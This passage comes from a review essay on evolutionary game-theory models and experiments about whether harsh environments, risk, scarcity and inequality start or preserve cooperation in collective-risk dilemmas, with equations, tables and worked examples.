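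With a target of 17, inactive cooperators also disappear quickly, but clusters of active ones survive and expand. Defectors that invade such a cluster destroy the benefit they would otherwise exploit, whereas in the ordinary public goods game, defectors near cooperators always get some benefit.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. A reward of 15 for a payment of 1 corresponds to c/r = 0.067, far below 0.16, the lowest peak for groups of 25. The payments in the smaller groups are also too low for De Jaegher's gap to occur. Every simulation began with about 50% cooperators, which favours intermediate targets even without a network. If groups of 25 with these payoffs formed at random from such a population, the replicator dynamics would lead to 16% cooperators at a target of two and 75% at a target of 16. At 17 and above, cooperation would die out because it would need more than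 50% cooperators at the start to survive.

The network's effect is clearest at a target of 17, where the barrier in a randomly mixed population is about 53%, so half the population is slightly too few. On a grid, some neighbourhoods have more cooperators than average, and cooperation can spread from there. Clustering thus raises the best target and produces more cooperation once cooperation is established. This doesn't show what happens on networks when contributing is expensive, the case De Jaegher's result covers. Szolnoki and Perc did find that at very low rewards, a small number of cooperators survived with a target of one but not with higher targets. That matches the left-hand side of De Jaegher's U, but they report no recovery at the highest targets.

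The target still matters when players can choose how much to invest. In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025), where benefits follow an S-shaped curve, a low target led to a single stable level of investment. At intermediate targets, there could also be a critical level that populations moved away from, so the outcome depended on their initial level of investment.

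Bacteria may cope with higher targets because many can detect how many potential cooperators are nearby. Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues (2024), in *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*, simulated 90,000 cells on a grid, with neighbourhoods of nine cells and targets of two to six. Some cells contributed only when the concentration of a signal molecule showed that enough cooperators were present. The signal was a by-product of cooperating, which made it hard for a cell to gain by faking it. At high targets, cooperators could eliminate the cells that neither signalled nor contributed. A cell that waits for the signal avoids most of the wasted contributions that make high targets dangerous for Szolnoki and Perc's inactive cooperators.

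## The view that scarcity and rising danger undermine cooperation

An environment can also be harsh because it leaves players with less to lose, which in the collective-risk dilemma means a smaller endowment, b. Whether this harms cooperation depends on whether the contribution shrinks too.

### A fixed payment from a smaller endowment

A smaller endowment leaves the starting barrier and the stable share of cooperators unchanged if contributors pay a fixed share c of it. Liu and colleagues use a payment of fixed size instead. Call it k, so that c = k/b. The payoff difference then becomes

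f_C − f_D = rbΓ(x) − k,

and cooperators become more common only where Γ(x) exceeds k/(rb). In groups of six with a target of three, Γ(x) never exceeds 0.3456. At a risk of 0.9, cooperation can therefore persist only if the endowment is more than 1/(0.9 × 0.3456), or about 3.2, times the payment. With a payment of 1, the results are:

| Endowment b | Share paid c | Starting barrier x_L | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that reach the target |
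|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 74% |
| 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.33 | – | cooperators die out | 0% |

Halving the endowment from 10 to 5 does moderate damage, while the much smaller drop from 3.5 to 3 ends cooperation.

Poverty thus weakens the incentive to cooperate, while danger strengthens it. The condition depends on the risk r and the endowment b only through their product rb, the expected loss, so doubling the risk while halving the endowment changes nothing. A drought that makes famine more likely but also kills half the cattle could raise or lower cooperation, depending on which change is larger. At a risk of 0.5, the endowment must exceed 5.8 payments for contributing to be worthwhile. If the endowment is below 2.9 payments, contributing is not worthwhile even when loss is certain.

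The standard formula overstates how much poverty harms cooperation when risk is high. Under the verbal rules, an endowment of about 1.8 payments is enough at a risk of 0.9.

### Rich and poor players

In *Evolution of Public Cooperation in a Risky Society with Heterogeneous Assets*, Liu and Chen (2018) model a game in which some players own more than others, but everyone who contributes gives the same amount. If a group misses its target, each member risks losing a benefit that is the same for everyone, as well as their private assets, which are larger for the rich.

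In one example, 70% of the population is poor, groups of six need three contributors and the risk is 0.5. With a benefit of 1 and a payment of 0.1, a rich player with assets of 2 has 3 at stake and breaks even by contributing if that contribution is pivotal 7% of the time. A poor player with assets of 0.2 has only 1.2 at stake, so the contribution must be pivotal 17% of the time. Liu and Chen found a stable state besides universal defection, in which all the rich and most of the poor contribute. Solving the payoff conditions shows that 52% of the poor contribute in this state. That share rises to 62% if their assets increase to 1, and to 67% if they increase to 1.8.

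Liu and Chen conclude that a wider gap between rich and poor hinders cooperation. But they narrowed the gap by giving the poor more without taking anything from the rich, so total wealth also rose. A fairer test keeps total wealth constant. If everyone in the example owned the average of 0.74, 72% of the population would cooperate instead of 66%, and 94% of groups would reach the target instead of 90%. Inequality itself therefore reduces cooperation somewhat in this example.

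At a lower risk, inequality can help cooperation instead. With a risk of 0.15, cooperation dies out in the equal population because nobody has enough at stake. In the unequal population, the rich can all keep contributing while the poor free ride, and about a quarter of groups succeed.

How much the poor contribute also depends on how many rich players they can rely on. All of the poor defected when they made up only 10% of the population, but most contributed when they made up 90%. Larger assets generally helped cooperation, but universal defection was the only stable state when the risk was low, the target was four and the gap between rich and poor was wide.

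Simulations in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk* also suggest that inequality tends to do harm. When players learned from their own results instead of copying others, unequal wealth could reduce cooperation and increase losses, and it made the rich richer and the poor poorer over time. In simulations in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, rich players contributed more when losses could recur, even if each loss took no more than a fifth of a player's wealth. People may not behave like these simulated players. In an experiment in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, poorer participants contributed significantly more than richer ones.

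### Living off a common stock

In Chen and Perc's model, the endowment depends on past cooperation. Each player on a grid belongs to five overlapping groups of five, and each group has its own stock of resources. In every round, the members draw their endowments from this stock, up to a maximum of b each. Each cooperator then puts back 1 unit, which grows to α units. The danger is that the stock runs out, so the model has no separate probability of disaster. The environment is harsher if the stock starts smaller or α is lower.

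Chen and Perc's main examples start with a stock of 50 and a maximum endowment of 10, so a group of five receiving full endowments draws 50 units per round. At α = 1, even if all five cooperate, they put back only 5 units. The stock soon runs out, and defectors take over the grid.

At α = 10, a group of five cooperators can replace what it draws, but a group with a defector can't. Clusters of cooperators therefore stay rich, while defectors become poor and start copying the cooperators. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster are poorer than those inside, but they shield the interior from defectors.

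At α = 20, three cooperators can produce more than a whole group needs. Defectors live well even where they are in the majority, and they spread into the clusters. At higher α, they take over completely and the stock eventually runs out, as it did at α = 1. Starting with too large a stock has the same effect, because defectors can live on it until the cooperators around them have disappeared.

This is consistent with the finding that a larger endowment helps cooperation. Raising the maximum endowment also increased cooperation over a wide range of conditions in Chen and Perc's model. Cooperation suffers when players have a reserve they cannot draw on immediately, because the reserve postpones the consequences of defection.

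A small initial stock did not harm cooperators as long as α and b were suitable, but cooperators died out when the stock renewed slowly. Chen and Perc therefore think cooperation is more likely to develop from scarcity than from abundance. They tested this on several kinds of network but warn that the result may not hold if players mix freely, since mixing would break up the clusters of cooperators.

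### When cooperating is the gamble

Someone with little in reserve also has to consider how soon a bad outcome would kill them. In *Wealth-relative effects in cooperation games*, Shuler (2019) simulated this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma called the Farmer's Game. Two neighbours each get 1.1 if they farm together and 1 if they ignore each other. A player who steals a cooperator's harvest gets 2.2 and leaves the victim with nothing. Each turn, players must also meet a survival cost q of 1.07, which they can draw from savings, and they die when their savings run out.

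Poor players start with 4 units and wealthy ones with 10, and in each round everyone plays one turn with each of four neighbours. A cooperator who loses the harvest in all four turns loses 4.28 units, which kills a poor player in the first round but leaves a wealthy one with 5.72. If everyone defects, a poor player loses only 0.07 per turn and can last about 14 rounds, but eventually starves because only cooperation or theft brings in more than 1.07. A cooperator loses as much in a single theft as it earns in about 36 turns of successful farming.

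Shuler compared several strategies on a grid of 400 players over 50 rounds. One was tit for tat, which cooperates until a neighbour defects and then retaliates, but forgives 10% of defections. When half the players started poor, about 60% of the wealthy players using tit for tat survived, and the poor ones did much worse. Players did better if they defected whenever their savings were low and played tit for tat otherwise. When 90% of players started poor, the only survivors were those who began defecting while they still had enough for two rounds.

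Making theft less profitable helped some players and hurt others. When a thief got only 1.2 and the victim kept 1, survival among wealthy tit-for-tat players rose from 60% to 93%, but only 20% of poor tit-for-tat players survived. Poor players who had relied on defecting did much worse.

The result depends on how well defectors can live together. In Shuler's game they earn 1 towards a survival cost of 1.07, so defecting is fairly safe. In Smirnov's example the survival cost is 2, and two defectors die after one round. Shuler therefore argues that the poor should avoid risk, whether it lies in cooperating or in defecting. That advice fails when the safe option provides too little to live on, as it may have for the hungry stag hunters in Ibbotson and colleagues' online game. Players in the Farmer's Game never change their strategies and nobody replaces the dead, so the simulation can show who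 survives but not whether cooperation would evolve.

### Danger that grows as cooperation fails

Poverty weakens the motive to contribute, and a greater risk strengthens it. Yet in several models, a danger that grows as people defect does not correct itself by leading them to cooperate.

*Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* makes the risk depend on how far a group falls short. With S contributors and a target M, the risk is

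r = tanh[h(M − S)] if S is less than M, and zero otherwise.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and h sets how steeply the risk grows with the shortfall. The players are on a grid in groups of five, and these outcomes are for a payment of 20% of the endowment:

| Steepness h | Risk with 2 contributors, target 2.6 | Outcome | Risk with 4 contributors, target 4.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
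| 0.1 | 6% | All defect | 5% | All defect |
| 0.8 | 45% | Both types persist | 38% | All cooperate |
| 10 | 100% | Both persist, with more cooperators | 100% | All defect |

A steeper rise in danger helps cooperation when the target is moderate, but can destroy it when the target is very high. A target of 4.5 can be met only if all five members contribute. When danger rises steeply (h = 10), a group with four contributors is as certain to lose as a group with none, so cooperators at the edge of a cluster contribute and still lose everything. When it rises more gradually (h = 0.8), a group with four contributors loses 38% of the time, while groups of defectors almost always lose. Cooperators at the edge then earn more than the defectors beyond it, and the cluster expands.

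The danger can also grow in a way that weakens the motive to contribute. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, assume that each defector multiplies a group's chance of escaping disaster by a factor ρ < 1, so the risk with d defectors is 1 − ρ^d. If ρ is 0.7, the first defector in a group of six adds 30 percentage points to the risk, but the sixth adds only 5. One player's switch to cooperation therefore reduces the risk least when the whole group is defecting, which is when the risk is highest.

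Suppose a disaster costs each member 10 and contributing has a net cost of 1. Contributing reduces a player's expected loss by 3 if the others cooperate, but by only 0.5 if they defect. Universal cooperation and universal defection are then both stable, and cooperation spreads only if more than about 34% of players already cooperate. Li and colleagues add players who pay extra to protect their whole group, which works only if enough of them take part. This protection reduces the loss that each defection causes, so defectors have less reason to start contributing.

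Liu and colleagues let the risk change over time with the behaviour of the whole population. Leaving out a constant for the relative speed of the two changes, their equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[rbΓ(x) − k]

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − x) − x].

Here u measures how strongly defectors raise the risk relative to how strongly cooperators lower it. The risk falls whenever the share of cooperators exceeds u/(1 + u).

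In groups of six with a target of three, an endowment of 1 and a payment of 0.1, the population can settle at 67% cooperators and a risk of 61% if u is 2. If u is 4, the risk rises to 100%, and 74% can keep cooperating. If u is 0.5, everyone ends up defecting at maximum risk, whatever the starting point.

Cooperation fails in the last case because the risk starts to fall once a third of the population cooperates, which removes the reason to contribute before enough players are doing so. Cooperators then decline and the risk rises again, but by then there are too few cooperators for anyone to have much chance of being pivotal. The dividing line is u = (M − 1)/(N − M), which is two thirds here. At that value, the risk starts to fall exactly where the pivot probability peaks, and cooperation and risk can rise and fall in a lasting cycle.

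Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when the risk changed sharply at a critical share of cooperators. If the risk fell only when more than half the population cooperated, about half could keep cooperating, with the risk at 32%. If the risk fell once 20% cooperated, cooperation collapsed. So a danger that is harder to remove can sustain more cooperation, provided that cooperation hasn't already collapsed.

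*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* seems to show that cooperation can survive after the danger has almost gone. It simulates 200 countries, a fifth of them rich, with four times the endowment of the others. Contributors in both classes give a tenth of their endowment, and the risk falls as more groups succeed. About 83% of rich countries and 78% of poor ones cooperate most of the time, reportedly at a risk below 10%.

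The paper's formula gives a higher risk, however. With the settings used, the risk is the square root of the proportion of groups that fail. About 15% of groups fail when cooperation is at these levels, which implies a risk of about 39%. A rich country is then pivotal roughly 30% of the time, so it needs a risk of at least a third to break even. The ordinary theory therefore predicts its cooperation at a risk of 39%.

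The poor countries' cooperation is harder to explain, because a poor contributor is pivotal only about 16% of the time and, at that level of risk, loses by contributing. Poor countries may cooperate because they copy rich ones, whose high payoffs come largely from their larger endowments. When countries could copy only others in their own wealth class, the rich kept cooperating but only about a quarter of the poor did. Committing a tenth of the poor countries to cooperate unconditionally raised the number of poor cooperators from about 40 to 135 out of 160.

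### When danger also raises the price of cooperating

Danger may also make cooperation more expensive, for example if storms damage the roads that people need to build flood defences. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* lets the payment k move between a minimum β and a maximum α. (This α has nothing to do with Chen and Perc's.) With the speeds of change set equal, the equations are

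dx/dt = x(1 − x)[rbΓ(x) − k]

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[μ₁(1 − x) − μ₂x]

dk/dt = (α − k)(k − β)[θ₁(1 − x) − θ₂x + θ₃r − θ₄(1 − r)].

Defectors raise the risk at a rate set by μ₁, and cooperators lower it at a rate set by μ₂. Defectors and high risk raise the payment (θ₁ and θ₃, respectively), while cooperators and low risk lower it (θ₂ and θ₄). All the coefficients are positive.

The examples use groups of eight with a target of five, an endowment of 2 and payments between 0.1 and 0.3. Universal defection with maximum risk and maximum payment is stable in every case. Solving the equations for the other stable states gives:

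| μ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | Stable states with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 70% cooperate, risk 0.22, payment 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 75% cooperate, risk 0.29, payment 0.1; or 75% cooperate, risk 0.87, payment 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 82% cooperate, risk 0.57, payment 0.1; or 77% cooperate, risk 1, payment 0.3 |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 86% cooperate, risk 1, payment 0.1 |
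| 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 77% cooperate, risk 1, payment 0.3 |

(The other coefficients are μ₂ = 0.3, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₄ = 0.6.)

In the third row, two populations can have the same share of cooperators even though one faces a higher risk and a higher payment. The higher risk gives players more reason to contribute, but the higher payment cancels this out. Groups succeed equally often in both populations, but average payoffs are about 1.86 in the safer one and 1.58 in the more dangerous one.

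Universal defection is always stable because rare cooperators are almost never pivotal. If 5% of the population cooperates, a player in these groups is pivotal about once in 5,000 games. Even when loss is certain, the expected gain from contributing is then less than 0.0004, while the payment is at least 0.1. Cooperators therefore keep disappearing, and the risk and the payment rise to their maximum. Universal defection would also be stable if the risk were fixed, but the feedback leaves defectors worse off and, by raising the payment, increases the share of cooperators needed for recovery. When loss is certain, that share is 24% at a payment of 0.1 and 36% at a payment of 0.3.

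Under some kinds of feedback, the population can avoid the worst outcome. In an extended version of the model in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, higher payments also reduce the risk. The population can then end up with no cooperation and no risk, or the risk and the payment can rise and fall while everyone defects.

The paper suggests that a temporary subsidy could help a population escape a bad state. If loss is certain and 30% of players cooperate, players lose by contributing 0.3 but gain by contributing 0.1. A subsidy that covered the difference could let cooperation grow past 36%, after which it could keep growing without the subsidy. If only 5% cooperated, the same subsidy would achieve nothing, because players would still lose by contributing.

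## Whether cooperation can start among defectors

A harsher environment can sustain cooperation once enough individuals cooperate, but it rarely favours the first cooperator in a population of defectors. For example, Smirnov's rule in *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* gives the condition under which a population of cooperators can resist a rare defector. It doesn't cover how the population came to cooperate, and Smirnov's simulation began with 30% cooperators.

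### The first cooperator

Universal defection is stable whenever a group needs more than one cooperator to reach its target (M > 1), because a lone cooperator can't change the outcome. Santos and Pacheco's proof relies on the fact that when nobody else cooperates, the probability that one player's contribution is decisive is zero, so raising the risk, r, doesn't increase the incentive to cooperate. A lone cooperator can make a difference only when M is 1, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

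Fontanari (2024), in *Cooperation in the face of crisis*, proved that universal defection is unstable under the verbal rules if loss is certain. But the incentive to cooperate is weak. When 1% of players cooperate, in groups of six with a target of three and c = 0.1, contributing gains a player less than a thousandth of the endowment on average.

Universal defection is also stable in Smirnov's pairwise game if players survive a round only when their payoff exceeds the survival cost, q. A cooperator with a defector earns S per round and two defectors earn P each, which is more. If S exceeds q, everyone survives and the defectors stay ahead in every round. If it doesn't, the cooperator dies after earning S once, while a defector among defectors earns P at least once. No value of q reverses this, but q has a large effect on how many cooperators are enough. With the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R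 = 3, P = 1.5 and S = 0.5) and ten rounds, the results are:

| Survival cost q | A cooperator with a defector earns | Each of two defectors earns | Share of cooperators needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 15 | Cooperators always die out |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Cooperators always die out |

At q = 2, defectors kill each other off so quickly that four or five cooperators in a population of 100 could start to spread, although a single cooperator would still fail. This is a strong argument that harsh environments favour cooperation.

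Without the sharp cutoff, cooperation can start from a single individual. Suppose that S is 1.2 and that players survive a round with probability 0.45 after earning S, 0.5 after earning P and 1 after earning T. In a long game, a cooperator and a defector play about 1.8 rounds together on average, but two defectors play only 1.3, because either of them may die. The cooperator can expect to earn 2.2, while a defector among defectors can expect only 2. Keeping a selfish partner alive was also worthwhile in the cold-night game, where cooperating became the better reply to a defector from the fifth night.

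### High targets and the share needed to start

Cooperation can be possible at a high target but unlikely to start there. In groups of seven with c/r = 0.35, cooperation can persist at low and high targets but not at intermediate ones, as De Jaegher found. At a target of two, it grows once about 10% of the population cooperates. The required share is about 74% at a target of six and 84% at seven. (Under the verbal rules, with a risk of 0.5, these shares are 5%, 64% and 77%.) At the higher targets, most of a population of defectors would have to switch before the payoffs favoured cooperation.

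Greater danger is a poor substitute for those missing cooperators. If every member of a group must contribute, Fontanari's equations imply that a population in which a fraction x cooperates will move towards full cooperation only if

r > 1 / [1 + (1/c − 1)x^(N−1)].

In groups of ten with c = 0.1, a risk of 45% is enough for cooperation to spread if 80% of the population already cooperates. The risk must exceed 98% if half the population cooperates, and 99.9999% if only a tenth does.

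### Luck and mistakes in small populations

The replicator dynamics describe a population so large that chance averages out. Santos and Pacheco also modelled a population of 50, in groups of six with a target of three and c = 0.1. At each step, one individual compares payoffs with another chosen at random and usually copies the more successful strategy. With an endowment of 1, a defector who meets a cooperator earning 0.1 less still copies the cooperator 38% of the time. Each step also has a 1% chance of a mutation, a change of strategy that ignores payoffs.

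At high risk, cooperators were in the majority most of the time in this population, whatever its starting point. Santos and Pacheco conclude that chance makes the starting barrier irrelevant. In their equations, mutations alone keep about two cooperators in the population, and when loss is certain, cooperation tends to grow once there are seven. Starting from none, the population takes about 32 steps per member on average to reach seven. At a risk of 0.5, it needs ten cooperators, which takes about 74 steps per member. Greater risk therefore makes cooperation start sooner, provided that mutation keeps introducing cooperators.

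This explanation works much less well for large populations. With 5,000 members and a risk of 0.5, mutations would keep about 4% of them cooperating, and the barrier would be about 17%. To cross it, more than 600 additional people would have to start cooperating at about the same time by chance.

Small populations also lose cooperation more easily. Fontanari simulated groups of ten that needed six contributors, with c = 0.1 and 80% cooperators at the start. Individuals copied only those who did better, and there were no mutations, so a strategy that disappeared never came back. Under these conditions, cooperation can persist in an infinite population if the risk exceeds about 0.334. In finite populations, defectors eventually took over at every risk Fontanari tried, but how long they took varied enormously.

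Fontanari measured how long cooperators last by what he calls their half-life, although it is strictly the time in which their chance of still being present falls to 37%, not 50%. Above the critical risk, this time grew exponentially with population size. His fitted line implies that it doubled with every 19 extra members at a risk of 0.5, and with every 47 at a risk of 0.4. Below the critical risk, larger populations lost their cooperators sooner, although the time levelled off at a minimum above zero. Exactly at the critical risk, the time grew only with the cube root of population size, so a population eight times as large kept its cooperators twice as long.

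A high risk therefore preserves cooperation very well in a large population, but chance rarely starts it there. In a small population, chance can both start and end cooperation, and which happens more often depends on mutations. Neither model is a neutral test of this, because mutations can always reintroduce cooperators in Santos and Pacheco's model but never in Fontanari's.

### Smaller groups and uneven networks

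Group size has opposite effects on the starting barrier depending on whether the target grows with the group. For a large population with c/r = 0.1, solving for the barrier and the stable share of cooperators gives:

| Group size N | Barrier, target of two | Stable share, target of two | Barrier, target of half the group | Stable share, target of half the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 4% | 80% |
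| 8 | 1.6% | 43% | 19% | 70% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 15% | 38% | 58% |

When two contributors are enough for a group of any size, cooperation starts more easily in larger groups, but little of it remains in the end. When half the group must contribute, larger groups make it harder to start as well. Fontanari found that the risk needed to sustain any cooperation also rises with group size in this case. With a target of 60% of the group and c = 0.1, he calculated a required risk of 25% for groups of five, 33% for groups of ten and 44% for groups of 20, approaching 100% as groups grow further.

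Santos and Pacheco infer that many local climate agreements may work better than one world summit. But in their model, each small group can prevent its own disaster. A regional agreement to build flood defences may resemble this, whereas one to cut emissions still leaves its members exposed to the effects of everyone else's emissions.

Groups can also vary in size. In a scale-free network, most individuals have few connections and a few hubs have very many. Santos and Pacheco simulated 500 individuals on such networks, where each person formed a group with their neighbours and groups averaged seven members. With a fixed target of three, large groups reach the target easily, so a cooperating hub earns a lot and its neighbours copy it. These neighbours then bring cooperation to their smaller groups, where the target is harder to reach. At high risk, this raised the stable share of cooperators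 considerably but lowered the barrier only slightly, and both effects were weaker when the target grew with group size. The mechanism also depends on cooperating hubs, but nearly all hubs defect in a population of defectors.

### Starting among relatives

Cooperation may have started where people interacted mostly with relatives, and then persisted among strangers. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) models this idea with a hunt that succeeds only if enough group members take part. In one example, at least four of eight members must hunt. A hunter gets 2 if the hunt succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, while a member who stays behind gets 3 or 0. If groups form at random, hunters can persist at about 47% of the population, but only if they already make up at least about 30%.

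Cooperation can start despite this barrier if relatives who share a strategy group together. In a simplified version of the model, suppose a fraction h of groups consist entirely of close relatives and the rest form at random. A rare hunter then expects 2h − 0.5(1 − h), which is positive once h exceeds 20%. Kristensen and colleagues let groups recruit members one at a time and found the same general pattern. Cooperation could start when relatives grouped together often enough, and in some cases it persisted after they stopped doing so. If it collapsed, a small increase in grouping with relatives didn't restore it.

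In the simplified version applied to the collective-risk dilemma, harshness can help cooperation start. A rare cooperator always pays cb and gains rb in the fraction h of groups made up of relatives, so cooperation can start if h exceeds c/r. When contributors pay a tenth of their endowment, more than half of all groups must consist of relatives at a risk of 0.2, more than a fifth at 0.5, and more than a tenth when loss is certain. Greater danger can't start cooperation among strangers in this game, but it reduces the assortment that cooperation needs. Spatial clusters of cooperators could provide this assortment in place of families.

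### Protectors, observers and elected institutions

Better technology for preventing disasters doesn't necessarily help the first people who adopt it. Li and colleagues show this with players who pay extra to protect their group. In their main example, protection works only if at least two of a group's five members are protectors. A lone protector therefore pays without protecting the group, however effective the protection would have been with a second protector.

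Protectors and defectors can coexist stably once protection removes more than about 53% of the risk. In a population of only these two types, the equations imply that if protection removes 70% of the risk, protectors must make up about 12% of the population before their share starts to grow. Perfect protection lowers this threshold only to about 7%.

A larger loss, by contrast, can start ordinary cooperation in the same model, because one cooperator always reduces the risk a little. How large the loss must be depends on how much one person can reduce the risk. In the main example, each defector cuts the group's chance of escaping disaster by about 75%, so disaster is nearly certain and a lone cooperator lowers its probability by only 0.3 percentage points. Cooperating alone would be worthwhile only if the loss were about 194 times the contribution, but the loss in the example is only four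 times the contribution. If each defector cut the chance of escape by 30% instead, a loss of 7.5 times the contribution would be enough.

Players who find out the risk before deciding whether to contribute are still at a disadvantage when rare, but a smaller one than unconditional cooperators. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty and adaptive strategy* assumes that every level of risk is equally likely. An observer who tolerates risks up to 0.8 contributes only when the risk is higher, so among defectors it contributes in vain in a fifth of rounds, whereas an unconditional cooperator does so in every round. But the observer also pays to observe in every round. Greater tolerance reduces observers' losses while they are rare, but it also means they contribute less once they are common.

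Simulations with 60 players support the second half of this trade-off. Observers increased cooperation and group success when their tolerance was 0.2 and observing reduced their payoff only slightly, but they reduced both at tolerances of 0.6 and 0.8. The runs without mutations started with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and observers, so they can't show whether observers could begin to spread among defectors. The runs with mutations led to similar conclusions, but mutations introduced the first observers in those runs.

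Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, come closer to testing whether cooperation can start among defectors. In their model, some contributors pay an additional tax to fund a local institution, which needs at least two such funders in a group of eight. The funders vote on whether the institution rewards contributors or punishes defectors, and a tie splits the money between the two. The group needs six contributors to reach its target.

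Cooperation starts more easily with rewards than with punishment because rewards return some of what the founders pay. Consider a group of two founders and six defectors, each with an endowment of 1. Each founder contributes 0.1 and pays a tax of 0.03, and the model doubles the tax to give a fund of 0.12. If the founders spend the fund on rewards, each gets back 0.06 and so loses 0.07. If they spend it on punishment, each founder loses 0.13, while each defector loses only 0.02. In simulations that started close to universal defection at a risk of 0.8, Garrido and colleagues found about five times as many routes to cooperation through rewarders as through punishers. Most of the population eventually became cooperators who paid no tax.

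Without institutions, about half of the groups succeeded at a risk of 0.755. The risk needed for the same success rate fell to 0.695 with punishing institutions, 0.675 with rewarding ones and 0.640 with elected ones. The claim in Garrido and colleagues' abstract that elected institutions help especially at low risk is true only in comparison with the very high risks at which groups succeed anyway. In their main example, almost everyone kept defecting whenever the risk was below 0.5, so cooperation still needs a substantial risk to start, even with elected institutions.

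### Evidence that could separate starting from preserving

An experiment to show that harshness starts cooperation would have to begin with almost no cooperation. Researchers could let players settle into defection, raise the risk for some of them at random, and see whether contributions recover. They would also need to reshuffle the groups so that cooperators couldn't stay together. A second set of players would begin with high risk and established cooperation, then continue under the same conditions as the players whose risk was raised. Both sets should end up cooperating if harshness can start cooperation, but if it only preserves cooperation, the second set should keep cooperating more than the first.

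Whether cooperation spreads also depends on the initial share of cooperators. In groups of six with a target of three and c = 0.1, a population that starts with 20% cooperators should return to defection at a risk of 0.3 but move towards cooperation at 0.75. A population that starts with 2% should return to defection at both risk levels. An experiment that started with 20% cooperators and found that higher risk increased cooperation would show that harshness can move a mixed population towards cooperation, but not that it can produce the first cooperators.

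*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) used much of this design. It reshuffled players into new groups of six every day and changed the risk after 14 rounds, from 0.6 to 0.9 for some players and from 0.9 to 0.6 for others. But players in the low-risk rounds already contributed 48 points on average, just short of the 50 that made up an equal share of the target. The experiment could therefore test whether danger strengthens cooperation and whether cooperation outlasts the danger, but not whether danger can start cooperation among defectors.

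If cooperation is more common in harsh habitats than in mild ones, it may have arisen in the harsh habitats, or it may have arisen in milder ones and only cooperators survived the move. Telling these apart requires knowing whether cooperation arose before or after the move.

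## Whether people contribute more when the danger is greater

In laboratory versions of the collective-risk dilemma, people contribute more when the risk of loss, r, is higher. But they also contribute when the risk is too low to justify it, and at high risk many groups still miss the target, sometimes by only a few euros. Even when the loss would be severe, cooperation can collapse if nobody knows the exact target.

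### Three levels of risk

Milinski and colleagues' 2008 experiment, the model for most later ones, used 30 groups of six students. Each student received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. A group needed €120, an average of €2 per player per round. If it fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left. Ten groups played at each level of risk, with the same endowment and target.

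A player who pays a total of x and completes the target keeps 40 − x. If the player pays nothing and the group fails, the expected payoff is 40(1 − r). A self-interested player should therefore pay no more than 40r, even when the group would fail without that payment. This limit is €36 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. At 10%, six such players would pay at most €24 between them, so they would never reach the €120 target. As in the basic game, it is also stable for everyone to pay nothing at all three levels of risk.

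| Risk r | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each player's expected payoff if nobody pays | Average amount collected | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €118.2 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €92.2 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €73.0 | 0 of 10 |

Contributions rose with risk, but much less steeply than self-interest predicts. At a risk of 10%, players each contributed about €12, which cut their expected payoff from €36 to €25. At 50%, a player who made average contributions in a failing group had an expected payoff of about €12, compared with €20 for contributing nothing. Someone who dislikes gambling should prefer a certain €20 from reaching the target to an even chance of €40, so the fact that only one group succeeded at this level probably reflects poor coordination more than a lack of motive.

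Many of the groups that failed at 90% risk missed the target narrowly. The five successful groups collected at least €120 each, so the other five averaged at most €116.40. A player who had paid €19 in such a group could expect to keep about €2, half of what they could have expected if nobody had paid anything. Abou Chakra and Traulsen describe narrowly missing the target as the worst possible result.

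Some students may have paid at low risk for the sake of the climate, because the money from successful groups went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. The experiment was also small. If risk had no effect on success, a gap as large as five successful groups against none would arise about 3% of the time, and five against one about 14% of the time.

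### A month-long game, played twice

Szekely and colleagues removed the climate motive by destroying all contributions. Their 286 participants in Spain received 100 points a day for 28 days and played in groups of six that needed 300 points. Everyone did better if all six contributed 50 points than if nobody contributed, because each then kept 50 points instead of an expected 40 at a 60% risk of losing everything, or 10 at a 90% risk.

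Groups reached the target 48% of the time at the lower risk and 75% at the higher risk. Average contributions rose only from 48 to 52 points, but this was enough for many more groups to reach the target.

Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment in June 2020 with 293 new participants. These are their estimates of how often groups succeeded:

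| Order of play | Risk | Success in 2018 | Success in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk first | 60% | 49% | 62% |
| Low risk first | 90% | 67% | 81% |
| High risk first | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| High risk first | 60% | 47% | 31% |

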